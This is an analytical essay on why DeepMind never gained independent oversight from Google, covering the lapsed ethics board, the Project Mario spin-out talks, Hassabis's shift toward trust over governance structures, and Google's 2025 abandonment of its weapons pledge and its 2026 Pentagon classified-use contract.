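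Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously. Hassabis declined to be interviewed, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

The two accounts can be partly reconciled. The contract could have stayed in force after the board it created stopped meeting, and it would have mattered only once DeepMind had an AGI to control. Suleyman's comment that the risks were decades away fits that reading, since the members would have had little to do until then. The founders might also have filled the empty seats themselves after Musk and Hoffman became competitors, and this could be the group that supposedly met in early 2016. This is guesswork, though, because neither the agreement nor a list of members is public.

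The agreement probably existed but gave DeepMind less protection than the "solid legal backing" Hodson's source claimed. Google owned DeepMind outright after the sale, and a parent company can usually replace a subsidiary's directors and have the new ones agree to change a contract, unless someone else, such as the founders personally, also has the right to enforce it. Somebody would also have had to decide when a program was good enough to count as AGI. And if the founders already had firm control of the technology, it is odd that they spent the next several years negotiating with Google for more independence.

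It also didn't cover the rest of DeepMind's work. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news came that DeepMind's health team would join it. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind told Hodson that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, but angry employees were already planning to leave.

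A board of DeepMind's founders could have kept an AGI out of Google's control, but unlike a board of outsiders, it would have left the people building the AGI to oversee themselves.

### Did Page get in the way?

There is no good evidence that Page blocked the board. Isaacson writes that Page "initially agreed" to create it, which hints that he later changed his mind, but Isaacson doesn't describe any order to shut it down. Suleyman's comment in 2016 shows that Page had heard the complaint about who chose the members, but not that he rejected it.

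Musk blames Page's attitude. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Page "did not care about AI safety", at least in those days (Fortune, 2023). This worried Musk because Google employed "probably two-thirds of all the AI researchers in the world" and Page was in charge of it. But Musk was running a competing AI company by the time he said this, and Page's conduct up to August 2015 was more mixed than Musk suggests. Page had accepted conditions that Zuckerberg reportedly refused, and he attended the meeting.

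The quarrel in Napa doesn't explain the board's failure well either. Four weeks after the quarrel, Page went to Musk's company for a safety meeting, so the two could evidently still work together. Their friendship ended only later, over the hiring of Sutskever. Losing a friend and a leading scientist to a rival may have made Page warier of outside overseers, but ordinary commercial caution was enough to end Musk's place on the board.

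The evidence best supports the explanation that Page lost interest. In October 2015, two months after the SpaceX meeting, he handed Google to Sundar Pichai to run Alphabet. He still had the authority to appoint new members to the safety board, and in 2019 Hodson called him "the closest thing that Hassabis has to a boss". The LessWrong review of Mallaby's book says that in about 2017 Google's founders understood the future of AI better than Pichai did, but weren't active enough in the company to offset his focus on the nearer term. Page did try to keep Sutskever, so he seems to have cared more about who was ahead in AI than about its oversight.

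Profit and competition would explain nearly all of this. Google badly wanted DeepMind, and promising to supervise a technology that seemed decades away was a small concession. Once the sale was complete, Google had no commercial reason to revive a board that might one day stop it from using what it had paid for. Neither Zuckerberg nor Schmidt is known for views like Page's, yet Zuckerberg reportedly wouldn't make the same promise, and Schmidt dismissed Suleyman's warnings at SpaceX before Page did.

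Page's reported confidence that digital minds would turn out well may have made it easier for him to let the board lapse. But someone who thought AGI was a long way off, as Suleyman himself was saying in 2016, would have seen just as little urgency.

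## Why did DeepMind not get independent oversight after 2015?

By the end of 2015, DeepMind's safety board had held one publicly known meeting, and two attendees were backing a rival lab. DeepMind's founders then asked Google for stronger oversight through a separate legal structure with outsiders on the board. They negotiated for about five years, but Sundar Pichai refused. The founders had the support of Larry Page, who had called Elon Musk a speciesist about a year before agreeing to the first deal.

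The fullest account is Sebastian Mallaby's *How Demis Hassabis Went From Idealist to Realist* (March 2026), an extract from his book, which relies heavily on interviews with Hassabis. Other sources support the outline. Ten people familiar with Hassabis's career at Google told Reuters that he and his co-founders tried to shield DeepMind from corporate interference, and that he worked for several years to spin it off or at least let it operate independently (Reuters, carried by bdnews24, 2025).

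### Project Mario

People inside DeepMind called the talks Project Mario. The founders wanted a "3-3-3" board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

If such a 3-3-3 board decided by simple majority, a decision would need five of the nine votes. The independent members would hold the deciding votes whenever DeepMind's three members and Alphabet's three disagreed. But they could not block anything that both the lab and its owner wanted, because those two would have six votes between them, so the board would have protected DeepMind from Google better than it protected the public from either company.

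In 2016 DeepMind's founders agreed a term sheet with Page. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before the contract is written, and most of its terms are usually not binding. Still, Page was chief executive of Alphabet and Pichai's superior, so his agreement should have counted for a lot. He had also just reorganised Google into several separate businesses under Alphabet, and a more independent DeepMind fitted that plan regardless of his views on digital minds.

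Pichai objected to the spin-out in November 2016 because AI was central to Google's products. He had written that spring that the world was moving from "mobile first" to "AI first", and DeepMind had become the best-known AI lab in the world after its AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March. Google could have survived the loss because it had a second AI team, Google Brain, but a spin-out would have put some of its best researchers beyond Pichai's control just as he was staking the company's future on AI.

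The founders then planned to take DeepMind out of Google with $5 billion of outside money, and Reid Hoffman offered $1 billion of it. He made the offer only about a year after OpenAI's launch, which is hard to reconcile with Mallaby's claim that Hoffman and Musk had used the SpaceX meeting to double-cross Hassabis. Either Hassabis had forgiven Hoffman quickly, or he mostly blamed Musk.

The $5 billion would have covered between seven and eight years of losses at DeepMind's 2019 rate of £477 million, or about $660 million, a year. But the lab's costs were rising, and Google supplied its computing power. Google also owned DeepMind outright. Hassabis and his colleagues could resign, but they would have had to leave their software behind and persuade their researchers to follow them. The plan may have been more useful as a threat than as a way to leave Google.

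The two sides met in January 2017, and the founders did not leave. Page supported the spin-out throughout the talks, but he left the decision to Pichai and arrived two hours late for one key meeting.

A second term sheet, in 2018, would have given DeepMind both independence and $15 billion over ten years, but this deal also collapsed. The funding would have averaged $1.5 billion a year, more than twice what DeepMind lost in 2019.

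### How the talks ended

Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks were over. Hassabis had told staff in a video call in late April, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises Olson's report. By then Pichai had succeeded Page as head of Alphabet, and Mustafa Suleyman had left DeepMind for a job at Google.

The founders had suggested a partial spin-out, or a legal structure like those nonprofits use. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Google replied that this made no sense after it had put so much money into the lab, whose losses it was still covering.

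The Verge's article on the same report, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, describes years of pressure on the lab to make money. DeepMind had improved battery life on Android phones and cut energy costs in Google's data centres, but outsiders could not tell how much this was worth. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the lab had "discussed and explored different structures" and that it had "operational autonomy". This understates the talks, which had produced two term sheets and a plan to leave.

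Olson also reported that the Advanced Technology Review Council, Google's highest review board, would oversee DeepMind's work from then on. Most of the council's members were senior Google executives. Olson did not report what had become of the Ethics Board that, according to Hodson, was supposed to control any AGI the lab built.

Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, which ended DeepMind's existence as a separate research lab. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as the company's latest move to keep from falling behind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier. Pichai's refusal to give DeepMind its own board looks shrewd from Google's point of view. If DeepMind had won one in 2018, he would have needed that board's agreement for the merger, or would have had to compete with ChatGPT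 using Google Brain alone.

### Page said yes and Pichai said no

Project Mario is the strongest evidence against explaining Google's conduct simply by Page's view of digital minds. One would expect a successionist with power over an AI company to resist outsiders who could stop its work. But Page agreed to let DeepMind leave Google's control. Pichai, who is not known for any view about digital successors, kept it there and gave a commercial reason.

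Almost any chief executive in Pichai's position would also have refused. Companies rarely spin off the part they expect to depend on most, and even more rarely continue to fund it afterward. We can therefore infer almost nothing about anyone's philosophy from his refusal.

Page's support is harder to interpret. It might show that he took safety more seriously than Musk claims, but it also fits the belief Tegmark attributes to him, that digital minds will almost certainly turn out well if people leave them free. Someone who believed that could welcome a well-funded lab that was free to pursue AGI without regard to search advertising. Page may also simply have liked independent companies, since he had just built Alphabet out of them. He could have had any of these motives whether or not he thought it acceptable for AI to replace people.

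Page's critics could reasonably reply that leaving the decision to someone else was still a choice, because Page had the power to make it himself. Until December 2019 he was Pichai's boss and could have overruled him without using his shares. After that, he and Sergey Brin together still held a majority of Alphabet's votes.

The reply is right that Page was partly responsible for the outcome, though "blame" may not be the right word. He knew what DeepMind's founders wanted, said he agreed, and didn't give it to them even though he had the authority.

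It is much weaker as evidence of his motives. Pichai ran nearly all of Alphabet's profitable business and considered the question vital to it, so many owners in Page's position would have backed down rather than overrule him. Page's lateness suggests that the talks weren't his top priority, but people are late for many reasons, and this is one meeting in several years.

The episode suggests that Page did not think the control of AGI was urgent enough to justify a fight with Pichai. Hassabis did, at least for a while, and was ready to give up Google's money over it. If Page had shared Musk's fear of extinction, he would probably have insisted on independent oversight. Optimism about AI, a belief that AGI was far away, or a loss of interest in running companies could explain why he didn't, without assuming he was indifferent to human survival.

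### Outsiders with no power

Page could not have used his votes without help, and there is some evidence that Brin would not have given it. According to Mallaby, Brin rebuked Suleyman over the independent panel that reviewed DeepMind's health division.

The rebuke is the clearest recorded case of either founder objecting to outside oversight of DeepMind, but it is poor evidence of successionism. The panel was reviewing patient data and hospital software that warned doctors about sick patients, neither of which had anything to do with AI replacing humanity. A founder may dislike paying outsiders to find fault with his business, whatever he believes about digital successors.

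In March 2019, Google announced its own outside advisory board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They objected to her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council less than two weeks after announcing it and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

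Google's staff brought down that council, and neither founder is known to have been involved. The employees objected to this choice of overseer rather than to oversight itself, since many of them had protested against Google's military work the year before. Any outside board raises the question of who picks its members, and that question would have mattered far more for the 3-3-3 board, because its independent members would have held the deciding votes.

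The review bodies that Google or DeepMind set up or discussed differed in how many outsiders they had and how much power:

| Body | Outsiders | Power over projects | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety board (2015) | Several, including Musk and Hoffman | None known | One publicly known meeting |
| DeepMind Health's panel (2016) | All members | None, but members could speak publicly | Ended after Google took over the health team |
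| 3-3-3 board (proposed) | Three of nine | A deciding vote if DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed | Never set up |
| External advisory council (2019) | All members | None | Dissolved in under two weeks |
| Advanced Technology Review Council | Few, if any | Google's highest review board | Reviewing DeepMind's work by 2021 |

Google tolerated outsiders only as advisers and filled its highest review board mostly with its own executives. Only the 3-3-3 board would have given outsiders real power. Most companies make the same choice, since their managers answer to shareholders and have little reason to give outsiders a veto.

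But some AI companies have chosen differently. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit board kept legal control even after Microsoft had invested billions. Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and gave it the right to choose a majority of the directors. Both companies made these arrangements when they were young and needed to attract idealistic staff. DeepMind's founders were asking for independent oversight after they had sold the company, when they had much less to bargain with.

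### "Safety isn't about governance structures"

Hassabis eventually decided that he had asked for the wrong thing. He told Mallaby that in the talks he had wanted to make safety "trustless", meaning that it would hold up even if the people involved didn't trust each other. He now thinks this is very difficult in practice. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he said, in a passage that *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes at length.

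He gave two reasons. A governance board, he said, probably would not do the right thing "when it came to the crunch", and a safety charter would have to set its limits years in advance, when nobody knows enough about the technology to set them correctly. So he decided to work more closely with Google instead of distancing himself from it. He expected that if he earned the trust of Google's leaders by succeeding alongside them, he could help decide safety questions when they came up. He described this as growing up, and as moving "from idealist to realist".

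OpenAI's history gives his first reason some support. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power it needed but lost because the staff and investors backed Altman. A DeepMind board that depended on Google for $1.5 billion a year could have lost a dispute with Google for the same reason.

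Alex Turner, who wrote *Why I left Google DeepMind*, spent more than two years on the lab's safety team and resigned in June 2026 over Google's contract to supply AI to the Pentagon. He agrees that a board might fail under pressure, but argues that a person who takes part in the company's decisions faces the same pressure with less transparency and worse incentives. That person owns company stock, is friends with the other decision-makers, and has come to see himself as part of the company. Turner also notes that Hassabis concluded that trust was better only after he had tried to get a semi-independent board and Pichai had refused.

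That history is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. People learn from failure, and Hassabis had spent years finding out how hard it is to write rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet. His second reason is a strong objection to a detailed charter but a much weaker one to a board, because board members can respond to things nobody foresaw.

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concluded that Hassabis's seat had produced very little. The Pentagon contract contained no binding concession to the employees who had objected, and its terms were "near the floor" of what Turner had imagined possible.

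Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, independently reached the same conclusion in his essay *Trust is not Governance*. He reviewed the lab's record, from the board that met once to the weapons pledge that Google dropped, and called the Pentagon contract the test of Hassabis's bet on trust. His criticism is harder to dismiss as a former employee's grievance because he still worked at DeepMind when he made it.

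One contract is limited evidence of Hassabis's influence over the years, because the public rarely hears about deals that a senior executive quietly stops. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Hassabis has also publicly defended working with governments, arguing that the world has become more dangerous. If he thought the contract was acceptable, its terms are better evidence of his opinions than of his influence.

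That defence of Hassabis weakens his case for trust, though. In 2014 the founders made Google promise to keep their technology away from armies. A promise like that is most useful when the people in charge later change their minds, for good reasons or bad, and trusting Hassabis gives no protection if he changes his.

Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for overseeing Google's military AI work, though he did not claim that a structure could remove the need for trust. A review body of seven senior employees would advise on contracts, with two seats going to Google Cloud, the division that sells to governments. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days, and managers could overrule or dissolve it. If they overruled it, this would be disclosed to all the company's AI staff in a yearly report. To dissolve it, they would have to give notice and disclose any breaches it had found. These rules were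 meant to make ignoring the body embarrassing enough that it would not need a veto.

The proposal depended on one person, Google's chief scientist, to appoint the reviewers. When Turner wrote it, that was Jeff Dean, who had publicly opposed autonomous weapons. Dean left Google in August 2026. In the same reshuffle, Hassabis became chief scientist of Alphabet, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). If Google had adopted the proposal, Hassabis, who doesn't think safety comes from governance structures, might now be choosing the reviewers. Turner's design would have survived this change better than a private understanding with Dean, because the existing reviewers and the reporting rules would still be in place. But it would have included no outsiders, so it was much more modest than what Hassabis had asked for in 2016.

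### The table after August 2026

The reshuffle also tested Hassabis's idea of a seat at the table. When he gave up his post as DeepMind's chief executive, Google did not appoint a new one. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the unit as a senior vice president and reports to Pichai.

Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the lab was becoming less separate (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. In the same article, a Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. The engineers were anonymous and unhappy about several things, including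 late models and 60-hour weeks, so they may have been inclined to interpret the reorganisation negatively.

Hassabis may have as much influence as before, and his Alphabet title could give him more. But whatever trust he had built with Pichai was personal. Kavukcuoglu has to rely on his own standing if he wants a say in a safety decision that Pichai would rather make alone. Under the 3-3-3 arrangement, the lab would have kept its three seats whoever ran it.

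In May 2026, some of DeepMind's London staff sought leverage another way, by launching a union bid. Nolan describes it as the first formal attempt to unionise at a frontier AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. A union could bargain over some of the decisions that the founders once wanted a board to review, but its members would be employees, no more independent of Google's success than Hassabis is.

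Hassabis still supports some outside oversight. In July 2026 he proposed a body to test the most advanced AI models from every company. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Independent experts would hold a majority on its board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The 3-3-3 board would have given them a third of the seats.

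At first, companies would voluntarily hand over their models up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew.

This is hard to reconcile with the flat statement that safety isn't about governance structures, but the two can sensibly be reconciled if Hassabis is objecting only to boards inside a single company. A board that restrains one company asks it to fall behind its competitors, which is when the pressure to overrule the board is greatest. A body that restrains every company at once removes much of that pressure, and it can have legal backing. Such a body would also remove much of the force of Pichai's objection to Project Mario, because Google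 could accept outside oversight without giving up the lab.

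## Why did Google drop its pledge not to build AI for weapons?

Google promised in June 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after thousands of its employees protested a Pentagon contract. It withdrew the promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Demis Hassabis co-wrote the 2025 announcement, although he and DeepMind's other founders had sold their lab to Google in 2014 on condition that no army would use its technology.

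### Project Maven and two pledges

Google supplied some of the AI that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, used to identify objects in drone footage, partly to help choose targets. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract, and resignations followed in May (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). TechSpot later reported more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations. Google confirmed it would not renew the contract, and days later it published its AI Principles (CBS News, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*).

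The principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract that year, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner's essay about his resignation.

Some of Google's leading researchers also signed a pledge of their own in 2018, organised by Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. They promised not to take part in or support making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The signatories included Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founders, Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, and DeepMind itself. The pledge covered fewer weapons than Google's own rule, but a change in company policy does not release the people who signed it.

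### What Google deleted

Google's 2018 principles, published under Pichai's name, set out seven aims and four kinds of "AI applications we will not pursue". The 4 February 2025 text in Google's *Responsible AI* replaced both with three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. A paragraph below the tenets explained how Google would choose its projects.

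| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in general | No technology likely to cause overall harm; if the risk is material, benefits must substantially outweigh it | Benefits must substantially outweigh potential risks |
| Weapons | No weapons, or other technology meant mainly to injure people | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned |
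| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes their widely accepted principles | Work will "stay consistent with" those principles |
| Armed forces | Work continues in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue | Companies and governments should create AI that "supports national security" |

Google already weighed benefits against risks in 2018, but it also banned weapons and some surveillance outright, so it could not argue that a particular weapon would do more good than harm. It has been able to make that argument since it dropped the bans in 2025. Outsiders could have caught Google breaking a ban, but they can hardly show that its managers weighed benefits and risks wrongly, especially if the project is secret.

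The old bans were looser than they sound, though. They covered technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and a general-purpose model like Gemini arguably has no such purpose, even if an army uses it to pick targets. Google Cloud was already selling AI developed at DeepMind to several militaries while the bans were in force. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts, which they thought broke its own rules. Google could perhaps have signed the 2026 contract without changing the 2018 text, but the contract would have been harder to defend.

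### The reasons Google gave

Hassabis wrote the 2025 announcement with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. They argued, among other things, that since 2018 AI had gone from a niche research topic to something billions of people used, and that bodies such as the G7 had published common standards for it. Those changes are a good reason to revise a set of rules, but not to remove a ban on weapons. Companies can still decline to build weapons with a technology that is in everyday use.

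Their other argument was rivalry between states. They described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead it, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. This explains much better why Google dropped the ban on weapons, since a company that wants democracies to win may feel obliged to help defend them. It doesn't explain why Google dropped the ban on surveillance, because that ban covered only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

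Google dropped the pledge about two weeks after President Trump's inauguration, which Pichai attended, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The new administration may have affected the timing, but Google also had earlier commercial reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic already had partnerships with defence companies, and Google's refusal had made it an outlier among the main AI developers, according to Dataconomy (2025).

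Human Rights Watch (2025) warned of a "race to the bottom". The privacy group EPIC objected that Google's new wording was vague (*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use*, 2025).

Hassabis denied that anything important had changed. "We're the same people who we were yesterday," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). In April 2025 he told TIME, "Nothing's changed about our principles" (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). He added that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win.

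Turner replied that Hassabis had announced the changes himself, so the two statements could not both be true. Hassabis's statement misdescribed the text, because two of the four exclusions had disappeared. He may have meant that Google had always weighed benefits against harms and still did. But the bans were meant to settle certain questions in advance so that nobody would have to weigh them under pressure, and Google had given that up. Critics have often quoted the remark alongside the classified contract, but Hassabis made it a year before the contract and was not defending it.

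### The Pentagon's demand

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI to develop military uses of AI (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each contract was worth up to $200 million. More than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, became public after the news site The Intercept sued for them. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that all four companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage" or help commanders make decisions. At this stage Anthropic, which later refused the Pentagon's terms, was as much a military supplier as Google.

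By December 2025, Google's Gemini chatbot was running on GenAI.mil, a platform open to all defence personnel. In March 2026, Google began supplying AI agents for the Pentagon's unclassified work.

The Pentagon then asked for more. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, it issued a memo on 9 January 2026 giving all its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms, which let a government use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic's existing contract ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in late February the Pentagon gave the company a few days to drop both limits. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military to stop using its products within six months. The label seriously threatened Anthropic's business with other government contractors, and the company went to court.

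According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI announced its own classified deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said it had kept the same two limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. After customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

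Inside Google, Turner organised a petition asking Dean to oppose a similar deal, and about 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed it. In March Dean and other researchers from Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google would never accept "all lawful use". As Turner acknowledges in the essay, readers have to take those conversations on trust.

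In late April more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reject all classified work, and over 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly. The employees argued that this was the only way to be sure Google's AI would not cause the harms they feared. Google signed the contract hours after the letter became public, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

### What the contract allows

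The Information, a technology news site, first reported the terms, citing a person familiar with them. Reuters could not verify the report, but Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source who separately confirmed the "all lawful use" agreement. The contract is not public. By September 2026, The Intercept had obtained a contract for OpenAI's classified work but was still waiting for Google's.

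Reuters' summary, carried by The Jerusalem Post, gives four main terms:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- Both sides agree that, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control", the AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.
- Google gets no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful decisions about operations.
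- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Legal experts told Nolan that the contract's clause on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The clause uses "should not", which expresses a wish. A lawyer who wanted to create a duty would have written "shall not" or "must not". Some press reports therefore overstate the clause when they say the contract bars both uses.

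Even a binding version would permit an autonomous weapon with "appropriate" human oversight, and the reported wording doesn't define "appropriate". The surveillance clause covers only domestic surveillance, so it doesn't protect foreigners.

Limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses also rules out less than it might seem. According to the experts Nolan consulted, US agencies can currently buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to AI systems legally, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance.

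The clause about filters may matter most day to day, because a model's refusals are the only limit that still works when its maker can't see how customers are using it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google has to remove any technical safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract also seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, a guarantee that Google's contract lacks.

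Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risks, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence, which was incomplete because OpenAI had published only part of its contract. The Pentagon wanted compliant models from OpenAI as well, and asked for "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle (2026), *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

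Google replied that it remained committed to the "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. An internal memo told staff that the company "proudly" worked with the US military. Hassabis was reportedly comfortable with Google's position because he thought it made sense to support elected governments in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

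Google's 2018 principles already allowed cybersecurity work, so Hassabis's examples don't show why Google needed to accept "any lawful use". Turner argued that even if Hassabis was right about the danger to democracies, Google could have offered the Pentagon some uses, such as missile defence, and withheld others. Turner conceded that the Pentagon would probably have refused. Google would then have had to turn down the deal and risk the treatment Anthropic got.

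Gemini is unlikely to fly a drone for now. One DeepMind researcher who opposed the contract told Nolan that today's large language models are too big and too slow to run on weapons. He worried about the precedent the contract set, because Google would find it hard to tighten the terms once the models were more capable.

### The drone contest

Google did turn down some military work in 2026. On 11 February, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop autonomous drone swarms that obey spoken commands, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cited records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. According to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*, Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson said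 it wanted to concentrate on projects "where our models are most effective".

The withdrawal suggests that Hassabis was at least partly right about Google's intentions. A year after Google dropped the ban, someone there apparently still had the authority to stop a project that was plainly about weapons, even after the company had entered the contest and done well. OpenAI, xAI and the defence software company Palantir had also advanced. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that even Anthropic had submitted a proposal, during its quarrel with the Pentagon over red lines. On this one project, Google was more cautious than Anthropic, which critics hold up as the better company.

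But a review like this works only when Google knows what the customer is building. A contest for drone swarms has a stated purpose, whereas under the classified contract the Pentagon can put Gemini to a new use without telling Google, so Google may have nothing to review.

### Why the protest failed this time

Fewer people protested in 2026 than in 2018, though the letter to Pichai had around a thousand signatures by early May. Google's employees had become harder to organise. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs had weakened the staff's bargaining position, and AI was starting to do some of their work. Many employees did not know about the contract, because Google never announced it internally.

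A few people resigned. Turner left on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, also gave notice in June, saying that "Google management has lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026). Mayrhofer is a pacifist who had long ago decided not to work for armies engaged in offensive warfare. According to Business Today (2026), he complained that nobody inside the company was debating the deal and that top managers were making most of the decisions.

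In October two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, followed. Kirsch said Google seemed to have little idea how the Pentagon was using its AI. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which Liguori said her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. If other contracts have the same clause, more people probably objected than did so publicly.

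Dean left in August, but there is no public evidence that he left because of the contract. Hassabis stayed. Turner thinks everyone who signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons should explain how staying is consistent with it, say they no longer stand by it, or quit. A signatory could answer that supplying a general-purpose model isn't the same as supporting autonomous weapons. That answer would be more convincing if Google had kept some way of finding out whether the Pentagon was using Gemini for such weapons.

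### What other companies did

| Company | Did it accept the Pentagon's terms for classified use? |
|---|---|
| Google | Yes, and it must adjust its safety filters on request |
| OpenAI | Yes, but says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards |
| xAI | Yes |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia | Yes, on similar terms |
| Anthropic | No; the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk |

On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, that had agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

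Larry Page called Musk a speciesist for siding with humans, yet xAI, which Musk controls, accepted "all lawful use" before Google did. Despite the founders' sharp disagreement about digital successors, both companies ended up selling AI to the same military on much the same terms.

Five of the six other companies in the table accepted. If ordinary companies accept at that rate, and a company under a successionist founder would certainly accept, then Google's acceptance should raise the odds that successionism played a part by a factor of only 6/5. Six companies are a small sample, and their choices weren't independent, since most of them had seen what happened to Anthropic. But the threat of the same treatment would give an ordinary company a reason to accept.

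The money in the contract was a minor reason, since even the full $200 million would be about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2025 capital spending. But the Pentagon's whole AI budget was $13.4 billion, and Google sells cloud services to many other parts of the government. Turner had warned managers that these sales, together with the antitrust cases against Google, would make the company likely to give in.

None of this explains why Google's terms seem looser than OpenAI's. Google may have had to offer more. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and that the researchers' brief for Anthropic had added to their doubts. Promising to adjust the filters would have been one way to reassure them. OpenAI also faced a much louder public backlash, which gave it a reason to insist on better terms, or at least to publicize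 the ones it had.

### Did Page or Brin take part?

The clearest sign of either founder's involvement dates from the Maven protest. The New York Times reported in May 2018 that Sergey Brin told a staff meeting he had discussed the controversy with Page and Pichai. Brin thought it was better for peace if the world's armies worked with international companies like Google rather than only with nationalistic defence contractors. His argument was about preventing wars between people and had nothing to do with digital successors.

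Google gave up Maven and adopted the ban while Page was still Pichai's boss. When it dropped the ban, neither founder had held an executive post for five years. If Page's beliefs were behind Google's military policy, we would expect the policy to have been looser while he was in charge than after he left.

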